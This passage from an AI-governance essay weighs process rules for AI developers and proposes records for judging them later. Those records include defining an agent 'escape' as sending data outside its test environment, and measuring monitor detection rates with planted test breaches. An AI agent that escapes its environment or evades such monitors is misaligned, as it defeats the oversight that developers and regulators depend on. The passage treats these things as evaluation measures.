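Casper and colleagues expect process rules to cost developers little, partly because the largest ones have already promised to do many of the things on the list. They mainly respond to the objections that the rules would burden developers and would lead to stricter rules later. If the information the rules produce persuades a government to go further, they reply, evidence-based policy is working as it should. That is a good answer to the worry about stricter rules. The objection about burden needs a more careful answer, because a cost that is trivial for the largest company may be heavy for a small one, and paperwork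 can take staff away from safety work. Process rules also haven't been shown to prevent accidents. Their supporters have a stronger case if they claim only that the rules produce useful information, a claim that a government can check within a year or two.

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since called for testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers, all of which resemble goals on the list of 15. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much evidence should come before expensive or restrictive rules. The expected-cost examples suggest that the amount should vary with the rule and the harm from waiting. A cheap reporting rule that a government can repeal needs much less evidence than a ban that would be hard to undo, unless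 the harm from waiting is irreversible.

Governments can also agree in advance which findings would trigger which response. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. A rule written beforehand also makes it harder for either side to change its standard once the evidence arrives.

### Records that would make a later comparison possible

Companies that adopt a framework now can make it much easier to judge later by recording information at the time, some of which can't be recovered afterward.

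Evaluators who lack outcome evidence should start by recording exposure. For AI agents, that means counting runs, grouped by what the agent could reach and what it was doing. The records should begin before the framework takes effect, to provide a baseline.

They also need to define each outcome before they see the results. For example, they might count an escape whenever an agent sends data to any system outside its test environment, even if this does no damage. If a company later improves a definition, it can apply both the old and new versions for a year, so that a change in wording does not look like a change in safety.

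Companies should report near misses by the same rules and measure how many they detect. Suppose two companies each plant 50 harmless test breaches among their agents' ordinary work. One company's monitors catch 40 of them and the other's catch 20. Over the following year, the first reports 80 real near misses and the second reports 40. If the monitors catch real near misses at the same rates, each company had about 100:

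80/0.8 = 100

40/0.4 = 100

The company with twice as many reports was no more dangerous than the other, but had better monitors.

A staggered rollout in random order would provide a comparison group for a while. An AI company could introduce a new review of agents' permissions one team at a time, and a regulator could draw lots to decide when each company's reporting duty begins.

Finally, supporters and sceptics of a framework should publish predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose the supporters predict that staff using it will find 90% of planted faults within a month, and the sceptics predict 60%. If staff find 17 out of 20, the likelihood ratio in favour of the supporters' prediction is

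(0.9/0.6)¹⁷ × (0.1/0.4)³ ≈ 15

If staff find only 13, the ratio is about 84 to 1 in favour of the sceptics. Before anyone plants the faults, both groups should commit to their numbers, and the company should say what result would make it change or drop the framework.
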